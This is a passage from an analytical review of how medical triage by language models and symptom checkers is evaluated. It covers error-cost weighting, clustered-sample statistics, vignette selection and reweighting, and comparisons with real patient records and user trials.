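The paper reports a mean penalty per patient of 1.86 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, slightly favouring Llama. These averages do not match the paper's own table. Claude sent 51 "refer today" patients to hospital immediately, at a penalty of 2 each, and kept four at the health centre, at 5 each. It also referred 19 patients whom the centre could have treated, at 1 to 3 each. The total is 141 to 179 for 200 patients, or 0.71 to 0.90 per patient. The same calculation gives 0.91 to 1.00 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Claude performs better. Llama 3.1 8B has a mean penalty of about 3.8.

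Always answering "refer now" costs 1.20. Gabriel and Olawuyi call any model with a cost below 1.5 "deployment-viable", and a rubber stamp would qualify.

Their broader point, that the best model depends on the relative harm of each kind of error, is right, and a simpler calculation shows why. Suppose that one under-triage error is as bad as *w* over-triage errors. With the error counts above, Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest total harm if *w* is between about 0.5 and 1.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 if it is between 1.6 and 7.5. Above 7.5, none of the models is worth using on these cases, because sending everyone to hospital does less harm. Many clinicians would put *w* well above 7.5 for a patient with meningitis. Sending everyone to hospital does this well only because half the patients in the set are emergencies, and it would do much worse with an ordinary case mix.

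Some scores set a value for *w* implicitly. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that searches for better triage programs by maximising 0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × sensitivity for emergencies. If half the cases are emergencies, a correct answer on an emergency adds only 35% more to this score than a correct answer on any other case. The system also rejects programs with accuracy below 50%, to exclude those that always answer "emergency". On IyàwóBench, such a program would have exactly 50% accuracy and pass.

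The weights also affect a model's behavior if its developers use them in training. In *CRS-Triage* (2026), raising the penalty for under-triage reduced under-triage but increased over-triage, while equal penalties gave a slightly better overall classification score. The researchers chose a penalty ratio of 3 as a practical compromise. No experiment can find the correct ratio, because it depends on how much harm people will accept to avoid crowded hospitals. A tester can at least publish the whole confusion matrix so that readers can apply their own weights.

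### Sixty-four responses, two patients

The 64 responses about emergencies came from only four vignettes, each in 16 versions. The model under-triaged 13 of the 16 versions of one asthma vignette and 15 of the other, but 5 of one ketoacidosis vignette and none of the other. A 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 64% for the overall under-triage rate of 52% would be appropriate only if the responses had been about 64 separate patients.

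Responses to the same vignette resemble one another, so each new one adds less information than a new patient would. Statisticians call such groups clusters and measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is close to 0 if responses to the same vignette are no more alike than responses to different ones, and 1 if they are identical. With *m* responses per vignette,

ICC = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*m* − 1)*W*)

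where *B* is the mean square between vignettes and *W* the mean square within them. For the emergencies, *m* is 16 and the calculation goes as follows.

1. The failure rates are 0.81, 0.94, 0.31 and 0, with a mean of 0.52. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.573. Multiplying by 16 and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of vignettes) gives *B* = 3.06.
2. Within a vignette with failure rate *p*, the squared distances add up to 16*p*(1 − *p*). The four sums total 6.81, and dividing by 60 (64 responses minus four vignettes) gives *W* = 0.114.
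3. The ICC is (3.06 − 0.114) / (3.06 + 15 × 0.114), or about 0.62.
4. The design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, is 1 + 15 × 0.62, or about 10.
5. The effective sample size is 64 divided by the design effect, or about 6.

The 64 responses therefore determine the failure rate about as precisely as six independent patients would. The figure of six is itself uncertain, because four vignettes are too few to estimate an ICC well. A standard formula, which is only approximate for yes-or-no data, gives a 95% interval of 0.3 to 0.96 for the ICC, which corresponds to an effective sample of 4 to 11. The four vignettes also describe only two patients, each with and without test results. Treating each patient as one cluster of 32 responses gives an effective sample of about 3.

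A reviewer of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* objected that the 960 responses were not 960 separate stress tests, and the calculation supports this. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already conceded that the small emergency sample limits the precision of their rates. For their eight planned tests, they also used a statistical model that allows for clustering. The main problem is how people read the 52%. It is strong evidence that the product mishandled this asthma patient in January 2026, at least by the study's own standard, but very weak evidence about how often it mishandles emergencies.

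A breakdown by medical specialty can make the same mistake harder to notice. The study's supplement lists an under-triage rate of 87.5% for "pulmonary" cases and an over-triage rate of 96.9% for "gastrointestinal" ones. The first figure describes a single patient with asthma, and the second a single patient with rectal bleeding. A note under the table warns against comparing the specialties.

### Error bars for clustered answers

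*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) for clustered questions. In one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by ignoring clustering. The ratio is almost the same for the emergencies in the ChatGPT Health study (19 percentage points instead of 6). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

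Miller's formula needs many clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 50, below which such formulas tend to understate the uncertainty. With only four vignettes, a more cautious calculation gives a 95% interval that runs from 0% to 100%. Another common method is to draw repeated random samples from the data and see how much the result varies. The software described in *evalci* (2026) correctly draws whole clusters instead of single responses, but four vignettes can be redrawn in only a few ways. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual intervals fail on small question sets, and for clustered questions it favours a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

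Running the same vignettes more often does not solve the problem. Miller separates the uncertainty due to the choice of questions from the uncertainty due to variation in the answers, and repetition reduces only the second. If the estimates for the four emergency vignettes are accurate, the standard error would be 27 points with one response per vignette, 22 points with 16 responses per vignette, and 21 points with an unlimited number. Sixteen responses to each of the four vignettes makes 64 in total. Collecting one response to each of 64 different emergency vignettes instead would reduce the standard error to about 7 points.

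Setting the model's randomness to zero does not help either. In an example of Miller's, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. Without randomness, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions. It also means the model is tested with different settings from the ones people use.

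Clustering matters much less for comparisons within a vignette. When two models answer the same questions, an easy question tends to raise both scores, so subtracting the scores question by question removes much of that shared variation. In one of Miller's examples, this cuts the variance of the comparison by a third. The factorial design in the ChatGPT Health study has the same advantage, so 16 versions of a vignette help measure the effect of a friend's remark but add little to an estimate of the failure rate. How confidently one can generalize the remark's effect to other patients still depends on the number of scenarios.

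IyàwóBench has a milder form of the problem. Its 100 emergencies cover only five conditions, and a program generated the patients with each condition from the same statistics. If a model handles most patients with cerebral malaria the same way, the interval of 96.4% to 100% is too narrow.

### What a clean sheet can prove

Adding the 128 error-free responses about textbook emergencies lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). The two rates are statistically compatible, because treating each of the six scenarios as one observation gives an interval from 0% to about 54% for the lower rate. A narrower interval, from 12% to 23%, seems to rule out 52%, but it ignores the clustering of responses within scenarios.

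The results for the textbook emergencies are less reassuring than they look, because the 128 responses cover only four scenarios. If the model failed in 53% of all textbook emergencies, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.47⁴) of getting through four randomly chosen ones without failing. The 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios it fails is therefore 53%. With 128 independent patients, the bound would have been 2.3%. A tester would need 29 scenarios without a failure to bring it below 10%.

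Most people would expect a model that recognises stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection to fail on fewer than half of the other classic emergencies. Medical knowledge gives good reason to expect this, but the test does not show it. The bound also does not apply to emergencies that are harder to recognise, because the researchers chose these four for being obvious.

### Using test theory to find weak cases

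Exam designers have long checked their questions by looking at who gets them right. Researchers have applied the same methods, known as classical test theory, to vignettes, treating each case as a question and each program as a test-taker.

Item difficulty is the share of programs that solve a case, so despite the name, a higher value means an easier case. Item-total correlation measures whether the programs that solve a case also do well on the rest of the test. To calculate it, the researcher correlates whether each program solved the case with its accuracy on the other cases. Exam designers usually want a value above 0.2. A negative value means that weaker programs are more likely than stronger ones to solve the case, which may be a sign of ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key.

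The 45 cases from the 2015 audit did badly on this check. The correlation could not be calculated for four of them, because either every program or no program had solved them. Of the other 41, 12 had a negative correlation. In an Australian audit from 2020, which adapted 30 of its 48 cases from the same set, 18 of 45 correlations were negative. Shared cases that were easy in one audit tended to be easy in the other, but those with a high item-total correlation in one did not tend to have a high one in the other. The measure therefore seems to depend on the programs as well as on the case.

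All 15 emergencies in the 2015 set had correlations below 0.2. A likely reason is that a cautious program, which sends nearly everyone to hospital, gets the emergencies right and most of the other cases wrong, so success on an emergency goes together with low accuracy elsewhere. Applying the usual cut-off would remove every emergency from a test of triage. When each case is correlated only with others at the same triage level, just one of the 41 has a negative value. This supports reporting accuracy by level, since handling emergencies and handling colds seem to be different skills.

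Item difficulty also reveals when a program has had an easy test. Symptom checkers often cannot process some of the cases, and in the 2020 rerun of the audit 194 of 990 attempts produced no advice. The Capability Comparison Score (CCS) corrects for this. *symptomcheckR* prints its formula with the codes for right and wrong answers reversed, but with 1 for a right answer it simplifies to

CCS = 50 × (1 + accuracy − mean item difficulty)

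The mean covers only the cases that the program assessed. A program that matches the average on those cases scores 50. In the 2015 audit, the symptom checker Symptomate gave correct advice in 9 of the 14 cases it assessed (64%) and ranked fifth of 15. But on average 69% of the programs had solved those cases. Its CCS is therefore 50 × (1 + 0.643 − 0.692), or about 48, which put it in eleventh place. Ten of the 15 programs changed rank.

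The CCS is less useful for comparing language models, because they answer nearly every case. If all the programs assess the same cases, the mean item difficulty is the same for each, and the CCS ranks them exactly as accuracy does. It also penalizes sending a patient with a cold to the doctor as much as sending a patient with a heart attack home.

### The danger of deleting hard cases

*Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* (2024) uses these measures to shorten a test. Its procedure deletes every case that no program solves and every case with a negative item-total correlation. It then keeps the cases with the highest correlations while preserving the mix of symptoms. The procedure was applied to 45 descriptions written by real patients and cut the sets for laypeople and for symptom checkers by 40%. Scores on the short and full sets correlated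 at 0.75 to 0.997, depending on the measure. Some of this agreement results from the method, because the answers in the short set are also in the full set, and the researchers used the same data to choose the cases.

The procedure did not work for the five language models. Nine cases were not solved by any model, another seven had negative correlations, and only six had positive ones. For most of the rest, the correlation could not be calculated, presumably because all five models had solved them. The researchers kept the full set of cases.

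The language models rarely solved self-care cases, so deleting the nine unsolved cases would have removed much of the evidence that these models over-triage people who could stay at home.

A case that every program fails is useless for ranking them, because it lowers each score by the same amount, but it may be the most important case in the set for judging whether the programs are safe. If a program solves 40 of 50 cases, and five of the ten it fails are cases that every program fails, deleting those five raises its accuracy from 80% to 89% without any change in its advice. Developers who then test new versions on the shortened set will not find out whether they have fixed those failures.

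When every model fails a case, the answer key may also be wrong. The asthma case without test results may be an example, because its label is debatable. A wrong label and a weakness shared by all the models can produce the same statistics, so a clinician has to review the case. If the label is wrong, the tester should correct it and rescore every model. If it is right, the tester should keep the case in the set and list it by name in the report among those that no model solved.

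## Whether the cases match the people who ask for advice

How the tester obtained the cases determines whether the AI's score on them also applies to the people who ask for advice.

### Sampling situations as well as people

Psychologists who want to learn about people in general try to test a representative sample of people. In the 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that the same rule applies to situations, so a researcher who wants to generalise to the decisions people face in daily life has to sample those decisions from daily life. Brunswik called this representative design and contrasted it with systematic design, in which the researcher sets each feature of the situation.

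His reason was that people judge things they can't observe, such as how urgent an illness is, from cues they can, such as pain, fever and age. Each cue is only loosely related to what is being judged, and the cues are related to one another. Kopka and colleagues give the example of chest pain with shortness of breath, which most likely means a heart attack at 85 and a panic attack at 20. A test that gives the same symptoms to patients of every age equally often removes that link, so someone who sensibly relies on age may do worse on the test than in real life.

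Crossing features this way is still the right method for testing whether a friend's remark changes the advice, but not for estimating how often users get bad advice. Representative design is better suited to that estimate, but it makes the effect of a single cue harder to measure, because cues that occur together in life are hard to separate.

Textbook cases fall well short of Brunswik's standard. One of the 45 vignettes in the 2015 audit describes a man with a painful, swollen eye and reports redness and tenderness "on the midline of the lower eyelid near the lid margin". A man at home would probably write that he has a sore red lump on his eyelid. Kopka and Feufel criticise such clinical detail, the equal split between triage levels, and the inclusion of problems that people would rarely look up, such as recurrent mouth ulcers, which are easy to recognise after the first time.

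Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) went further in *Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models*, an early version of the RepVig study, and argued that a textbook case has no real triage level. This seems too strong, because two physicians can read an invented case and agree on a level, which is also how the RepVig team labelled its real cases.

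Hospital records don't fully solve this problem either. Patients in a clinic have already decided that they need professional care, whereas self-triage tools are for people who are still deciding (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026, *Symptom checkers*).

### Posts from people who were still deciding

For RepVig, Kopka and colleagues collected 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. Removing duplicates and posts over 1,000 characters left 5,388. They then drew posts at random to fill quotas based on the symptoms people enter into symptom checkers, such as five posts about muscle or bone pain and one about chest pain.

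The researchers read 526 posts and kept 45. They rejected 423 because, for example, the writer had already seen a doctor, had no current symptoms, needed a picture to explain the problem or gave too little detail. They excluded another 58 because the quotas they fell into were already full. They corrected typing errors and standardised units in the 45 posts but otherwise left the wording alone.

The researchers gave the posts to 198 American laypeople, 12 symptom checkers and five language models that are now old (GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2, PaLM 2 and Pi). The symptom checkers and language models were more accurate on the posts than on the 45 audit cases (odds ratios 2.00 and 1.52), but laypeople's accuracy did not differ significantly.

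The posts also had a very different case mix, so the results don't establish that programs handle patients' own wording better. The accuracies that Kopka and colleagues report for each level imply that the set contained 2 emergencies, 30 non-emergency cases and 13 self-care cases, instead of 15 of each. The middle column below shows what the total accuracy on the standard cases would be with the posts' case mix, if accuracy at each level stayed the same.

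| | Standard cases | Standard cases, with the posts' mix | Patients' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 60.9% | 62.1% | 62.4% |
| Language models | 57.8% | 67.0% | 67.6% |
| Symptom checkers | 48.9% | 52.0% | 67.8% |

The language models scored higher on the posts than on the standard cases almost entirely because the two sets had different mixes of correct answers. The models tended to recommend seeing a doctor, which was right for 67% of the posts and 33% of the standard cases, so a program that always gave that advice would also have scored higher on the posts.

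At the self-care level, the models gave 4 correct responses out of 65 (6%) on real posts, compared with 19% on the standard cases. Laypeople also recognised self-care less often in the posts. One possible reason is that people who post are worried and their messages show it. A vague post may also lead both the physicians who label it and the model that reads it to favour a doctor's visit, which would raise accuracy without making the advice more useful.

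The mix explains little of the symptom checkers' gain, which appeared at every level. However, their results on the standard cases came from 2020, and the team entered the posts between October 2023 and January 2024, so the apps may have improved in the meantime. The scoring was also generous, because an app got credit if either of two students who entered the post received the right advice. The filtering had also removed the posts that would have been hardest for an app to process. Any of these could have raised the scores, and Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot identify the cause.

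The same gap in time affects the change in rankings. NHS 111, the British health service's tool, rose from eighth on the standard cases to joint first on the posts, and Drugs.com fell from first to joint seventh. The language models were tested on both sets within two days, and their rankings also changed, with Llama 2 rising from last to second and Claude 2 falling from third to last. But the best model got 32 posts right and the worst 29, so chance could easily have produced that order.

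Kopka and colleagues also found that laypeople recognised emergencies more often in the posts (79% against 68%). They suggest that real emergencies may be clearer than textbook ones, but this is based on two posts. They also suggest that tools should focus on helping people recognise what they can treat themselves, which may be sensible.

Real posts also represent only the people who write them. The physicians thought that 32 of the 45 writers needed a doctor or an emergency department. The share is probably lower among everyone who wonders about a symptom. If it were 20%, with emergencies making up 0.5% of all cases, the language models' overall score would be 24% instead of 68%, assuming the same accuracy at each level.

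### From 3.2 million assessments to 514 vignettes

Germany's medical on-call service records people's answers to a structured triage questionnaire. People reach the service by dialling 116117, filling in an online form or going to a shared counter in a hospital. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (Seidel, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) describes the six-step method used to build the weighted set of cases, whose composite patients were mentioned earlier, from a full year of these assessments, 3.2 million in total.

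1. They drew a random sample of 50,000 assessments, because the grouping method becomes too slow with millions.
2. A language model trained on German text converted each set of questions and answers into a list of numbers, so that assessments with similar content had similar numbers. The researchers left out the triage result.
3. A program started with every assessment in its own group and repeatedly merged similar groups, stopping at 593.
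4. The researchers kept the 498 groups with at least 30 assessments, and added 16 smaller ones in which every patient had been sent to hospital or an ambulance. The resulting 514 groups held 48,400 assessments, or 96.8% of the sample.
5. For each group, a program started from the real assessment closest to the centre. It altered the answers to bring them closer still, then added answers to make the case more complete. In 126 groups, the real assessment survived unchanged.
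6. GPT-4.1 turned each result into a short text, and the size of the group became the vignette's weight.

The weight is the main advance over earlier sets. If a program fails a vignette whose group holds 200 of the 50,000 assessments, the failure represents about 12,700 assessments a year. This assumes that the program would fail the whole group, which may not be true. The assessments are grouped by similar wording, but two patients whose answers differ only in whether they are short of breath may need very different advice.

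The 96.8% figure is also weaker evidence of coverage than it looks. The program put every assessment into some group, so the figure only measures the share in groups the researchers kept. Comparing the vignettes with the whole year's data gives a better estimate of population coverage, the share of real patients who resemble at least one test case. In that comparison, 90.1% of assessments matched at least one vignette, and more than 310,000 matched none.

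Some patients remain over-represented even after weighting.

| | Sample | Weighted vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Women and girls | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Aged 14 to 49 | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| Aged 9 to 13 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Needs care as soon as possible | 43.9% | 50.5% |
| Does not need care within 24 hours | 14.0% | 7.7% |
| Emergency | 7.5% | 6.1% |

This happens because only one patient represents each group. If women make up 55% of a group with back pain, the vignette will usually describe a woman, and its weight will count the men in the group too. Seidel and colleagues changed the recorded gender in the vignettes where this made medical sense, and the German triage software changed its advice in only three, all about urinary problems. A language model might react more strongly, as DeepSeek did in the gender-swap test.

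Giving men's vignettes more weight would distort the mix of symptoms, because each weight applies to a group of symptoms rather than an individual patient. It might be better to write a male and a female version of each suitable vignette and split the weight between them according to the actual proportions of men and women in that symptom group. The researchers say future releases could include this. Age is harder to swap because it changes both the questions and the likely diseases.

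The set is not yet ready to use as a test. In a preliminary review, medical experts found contradictory timelines and missing details, such as how an accident happened, and five experts still have to agree on the correct triage levels. Its cases will also describe people who contacted an on-call service about problems they considered urgent, and these people may be quite different from those who ask a chatbot about a mole or a blood test.

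### Common patients and rare emergencies

A case set built for population coverage concentrates on common patients, while one built for branch coverage deliberately includes rare ones. These aims conflict in the German data. The 79 groups that Seidel and colleagues dropped contained 1,600 assessments, of which 151 were emergencies. In the full year, that would be roughly 9,600. The exception for small emergency groups could not cover them all. For example, a group with 28 patients sent to hospital and one sent to a family doctor would be too small for the main rule and too mixed for the exception.

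The vignettes are also likely to miss emergencies in the groups that remained. Of the 3,594 emergencies in the 514 groups, 1,046 (29%) were in groups where a different urgency level was the most common. The single vignette for such a group will usually describe a less urgent patient. A program could therefore do well on every vignette and still miss the patients triage most needs to catch, those whose emergencies resemble common cases.

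Random sampling does not solve the problem at any practical sample size. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assume that 0.5% of the problems people enter into a symptom checker are acute and life-threatening. At that rate, a random set of 45 cases has an 80% chance of containing none. They calculate that a study needs 310 episodes at each of four levels of severity to measure an accuracy of about 90% to within five percentage points. Finding 310 life-threatening episodes by random recruitment would take 62,000 episodes in total.

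If testers could choose how many cases to collect at each level, 1,240 would be enough for the same precision. The raw score would badly over-represent emergencies, but testers could correct for this when calculating the total.

### Reweighting a score

Overall accuracy is the sum, over all triage levels, of each level's share of the patients multiplied by the accuracy at that level:

accuracy = Σ *s*ᵢ*a*ᵢ

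Here *s*ᵢ is the share of patients whose correct level is *i*, and *a*ᵢ is the accuracy for those patients. A tester can keep the measured accuracies and replace the test set's shares with those of any other population. The table does this for the clear cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, using an invented mix of users.

| Correct level | Accuracy | Share in the test | Invented share of users | Accuracy × invented share |
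|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 35.2% | 26.7% | 50% | 17.6% |
| B: doctor in the next few weeks | 93.0% | 26.7% | 30% | 27.9% |
| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 76.9% | 33.3% | 17% | 13.1% |
| D: emergency department now | 48.4% | 13.3% | 3% | 1.5% |

Overall accuracy is about 60%, compared with 66% for the mix in the test. Other plausible mixes would change this figure much more, even with the same advice from the product. If 80% of users could stay at home and the other shares were 12%, 7% and 1%, accuracy would be 45%. With shares of 20%, 50%, 25% and 5%, in the same order, it would be 75%.

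Newer models' scores also depend on the mix of questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically acceptable answers to 88% of 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81% and Grok 4.1 to 74%. All three did worse on the riskier questions, so they would have scored lower on a set with more of them.

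A realistic mix of cases also makes overall accuracy a poor measure of safety. With the invented shares in the table, recognising every emergency would raise ChatGPT Health's accuracy by only 1.5 points. Counting each type of error separately is more useful. Among 100,000 users with this mix of cases, about 1,550 of the 3,000 with emergencies would get advice to wait, and about 32,400 of the 50,000 who could stay at home would get advice to see a doctor.

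Reweighting changes only how much each level contributes to those counts. It assumes that the test cases at each level are typical of the patients at that level. Including the four textbook emergencies would cut the estimate of missed emergencies from 1,550 to about 520, and reweighting the four levels can't determine which figure is closer to the truth.

Reweighting can also make a result less certain. The stay-at-home level gets half the weight in the example but contains only four scenarios, on which accuracy ranged from 3% to 59%. If the scenarios are treated as four independent observations, this level alone contributes a standard error of about six percentage points to the total, which is as large as the difference between 60% and 66%.

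Reweighting the results can't account for kinds of patients the test left out. The calculation above excludes cases with two acceptable triage levels, which made up half the scenarios in the study and may be common among real users. Reweighting also can't correct a wrong reference standard or wording that no patient would use. And it requires knowing what share of real users belongs at each triage level, which is difficult to find out because their messages don't come labeled with the correct level.

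### Cases that people had already got wrong

Testers can also base cases on past mistakes. Swedish health care providers must report events that caused or could have caused serious harm, and *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* started with 146 such reports about telephone triage and advice from 2010 to 2021. The researchers excluded 77, mostly because the reports lacked information, and turned the other 69 into vignettes. Seven physicians then played the patients and entered each case into a rule-based symptom checker that most Swedish regions use.

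The checker gave the correct urgency level in 91% of 390 trials, and the correct level or a more urgent one in 94%. These are good results on cases that had gone wrong before, but they do not show that the checker is better than the nurses. The researchers selected cases that the telephone service got wrong, so the service would score close to zero on them even if it handled nearly all other callers correctly. A set of the checker's past mistakes would make the nurses look better.

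The cases may also have suited this kind of program. An earlier study of malpractice claims found that the main causes of error in Swedish telephone triage were nurses not following the decision guide or not listening to the caller. A program with fixed rules does not skip questions. The tested program's rules came from the same national guide that three of the authors used to set the correct answers, so the test partly measured how closely the program followed that guide. Some of the authors work for Platform24, a digital health care company.

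Serious events also produce an unusual mix of cases. Three quarters of the trials involved patients who needed care immediately, and none involved someone who could stay at home. A system that always answered "immediately" would have scored 75% for accuracy and 100% for safety. The researchers warn against applying their figures to the system as a whole. They also removed patients with extremely atypical symptoms, reasoning that nobody could have prevented those errors.

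The researchers discarded 58 trials because the physicians entering the cases had left out symptoms or added new ones, and 35 more because five vignettes were too vague. In all 93, the checker's advice was appropriate for what the physicians had entered, so the exclusions did not inflate the score. But patients may well make more mistakes than these physicians, who had a written description in front of them.

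The set was most useful for finding specific faults. All 25 under-triage errors came from four vignettes. In two, the program never asked a necessary question because its content had gaps. The other two described children who were unusually thirsty or urinating a lot, which can be an early sign of type 1 diabetes. Under the national guide, a clinician should assess such a child within a few hours, but the program's designers had deliberately extended this to 24 hours if the user reported no vomiting, confusion or other warning signs. All seven physicians received the 24-hour advice in both cases.

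## What happens with real records and real people

Researchers were testing doctors with vignettes long before language models existed, so they have had time to check whether doctors who do well on vignettes also do well in a clinic.

### Doctors on paper and in the clinic

In *Comparison of Vignettes, Standardized Patients, and Chart Abstraction* (2000), John Peabody and colleagues sent standardised patients, actors trained to present a particular illness, to 20 doctors at two American clinics for veterans. The doctors did not know which patients were actors. The same doctors worked through written vignettes of the same cases, and the researchers scored the clinics' records of the actors' visits. On a checklist of good care, the doctors averaged 76% with the actors and 71% on the vignettes, while the records scored 66%. Peabody's team repeated the comparison in 2004 with 116 doctors and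 got 73%, 68% and 63%.

The vignettes matched what the doctors did with the actors more closely than the records did, so many researchers regard vignettes as a valid measure of care. Records probably scored lowest because doctors don't write down everything they ask and do. A tester who treats a record as a complete account of the patient will miss whatever the doctor left out.

Later work in poorer countries found a much larger difference, known as the know-do gap. Manoj Mohanan and colleagues studied 340 health care practitioners in rural Bihar, India, most of whom had no formal medical training. When a vignette described a child with diarrhoea, 21% proposed a potentially harmful treatment. When an actor posed as the parent of such a child, 72% did. Vignettes slightly understated how well the American doctors performed in practice and greatly overstated how well the Bihar practitioners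 did.

Neither result transfers directly to language models. Peabody's vignettes came in stages, so doctors had to say what they would ask and examine before getting the findings, whereas most triage vignettes give all the facts at once. The know-do gap also has causes that don't apply to a model, such as a crowded waiting room or a parent who expects medicine. A model responds to a real message much as it would to a test message with the same words, but real people word their messages differently from the test cases.

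### Testing on records

*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that only 5% of 519 studies of language models in health care used data from real patient care, while 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for example with questions from licensing exams.

*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 decision models of the same type as Jev on 233 synthetic cases and 10,000 real ones. The best models triaged 72.1% of the synthetic cases correctly and agreed with an existing triage algorithm on 56.1% of the real ones.

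The lower figure for real cases measures agreement with another program, which makes mistakes of its own, so the 16-percentage-point gap does not show that the models are less accurate on real cases. Suppose the algorithm triages 80% of patients correctly. A perfect model would then agree with it on only 80% of patients. A model that agreed with it on 56.1% could be right on as many as 76%, if it was right wherever the algorithm was wrong, or as few as 36%, if it made all the same mistakes. The case mix may also differ between the two sets. A fairer comparison would use one standard for both, for example by having the same physicians label the synthetic cases and a few hundred of the real ones.

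Decision models did better at a narrower job, recognising emergencies early in an assessment. The best one received only demographic details, the main complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs. It reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.87, meaning it would rank a random emergency above a random non-emergency 87% of the time. With an error margin of 5%, it could rule an emergency in or out for about half of users, so Bontrup suggests using such models to shorten assessments but not to replace triage programs. The choice of margin needs care because, if one user in 100 had an emergency, a program that ruled out emergencies for everyone would be wrong only 1% of the time.

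Large sets of records are most useful for measuring failures at a single triage level. Heerschap and colleagues demonstrated SAFE-Triage, their framework for evaluating triage tools, with 40 vignettes. Only five described patients at level 1 of the Emergency Severity Index. If a tool under-triaged three of those five, the 95% interval for its failure rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The clinicians who reviewed GPT-5.2's triage recommendations for the vignettes rated their appropriateness 5.35 out of 6 on average.

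In the 10,030 hospital records, both tools often assigned a less urgent level to patients whom nurses had put at level 1, a weakness that those ratings did not show. GPT-5.2, the better of the two tools, did this for 67.1% of these patients, and the other tool did it for 85.1%.

These errors differ in seriousness. When GPT-5.2 was wrong, it was almost always off by a single level, and it was off by two or more for only 1.9% of level 1 patients. The other tool put 45.1% of level 1 patients at level 3 or lower. If a program wrongly places someone at home at level 2, they should still get advice to go to hospital, though perhaps not to call an ambulance. If it places them at level 3, they could face a long wait when they need help breathing.

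The nurses also had an advantage because they could see the patients and had their vital signs, which neither tool received. Some level 1 patients may be impossible to distinguish from level 2 patients using a written history alone. Nobody has measured how many, because that would require experts to triage the same patients from the same text.

Every patient in the analysis was later admitted, and only 43 of the 10,030 were at level 4 or 5, so the analysis can't show whether either tool would recognise people who could safely stay at home. It probably also overstates the second tool's performance, because Heerschap and colleagues had fitted its statistical model to the same records.

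Language models also performed moderately on other hospital data. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, a summary of the research by the company OwnYourAI, describes how seven models triaged 39,375 patients from a university emergency department. Some agreed moderately with the physicians, but none agreed strongly. The models did best when the problem had a clear location in the body and struggled when they had to judge severity.

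Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. In four studies of adult emergency patients, AI models predicted critical illness or deterioration with a combined AUC of 0.874. Few researchers had checked their models on patients from elsewhere. Ashour and El-Banna warn that a high AUC does not show that a tool beats ordinary triage at the cut-off a hospital would use.

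### Healthy people acting as patients

Records also leave out the person who has to describe the symptoms and decide what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, included people in that role. Ranji described this trial.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on which of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right for each. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

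Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in Britain each worked through one or two scenarios. They had to choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

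| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Language models playing the users, with a model's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model's help | Under 34.5% in each group | Under 44.2% in each group |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who had a model's help, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

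GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 94.7% of its responses when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with people. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

Even when a model suggested the right condition, people often didn't adopt it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than among the models' suggestions.

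Small differences in wording sometimes led to very different advice. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

This trial is also one of the few to compare simulated patients with real people, and the simulated patients predicted real people's results poorly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the participants played by language models were either all right or all wrong. Real participants varied much more. When simulated participants scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only about two to three points higher, and for two of the three models the margin of error included no relationship. Scores on multiple-choice exam questions about the same conditions predicted real participants' results no better.

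However, the participants were also acting, working from written scenarios with no symptoms of their own. Someone with a real headache can check whether her neck is stiff, but a participant knows only what is in the scenario. Fear might make a real patient write more carefully, or make her too impatient to write at all. Bean and colleagues used scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they acknowledge that this left out the stress of a frightening illness.

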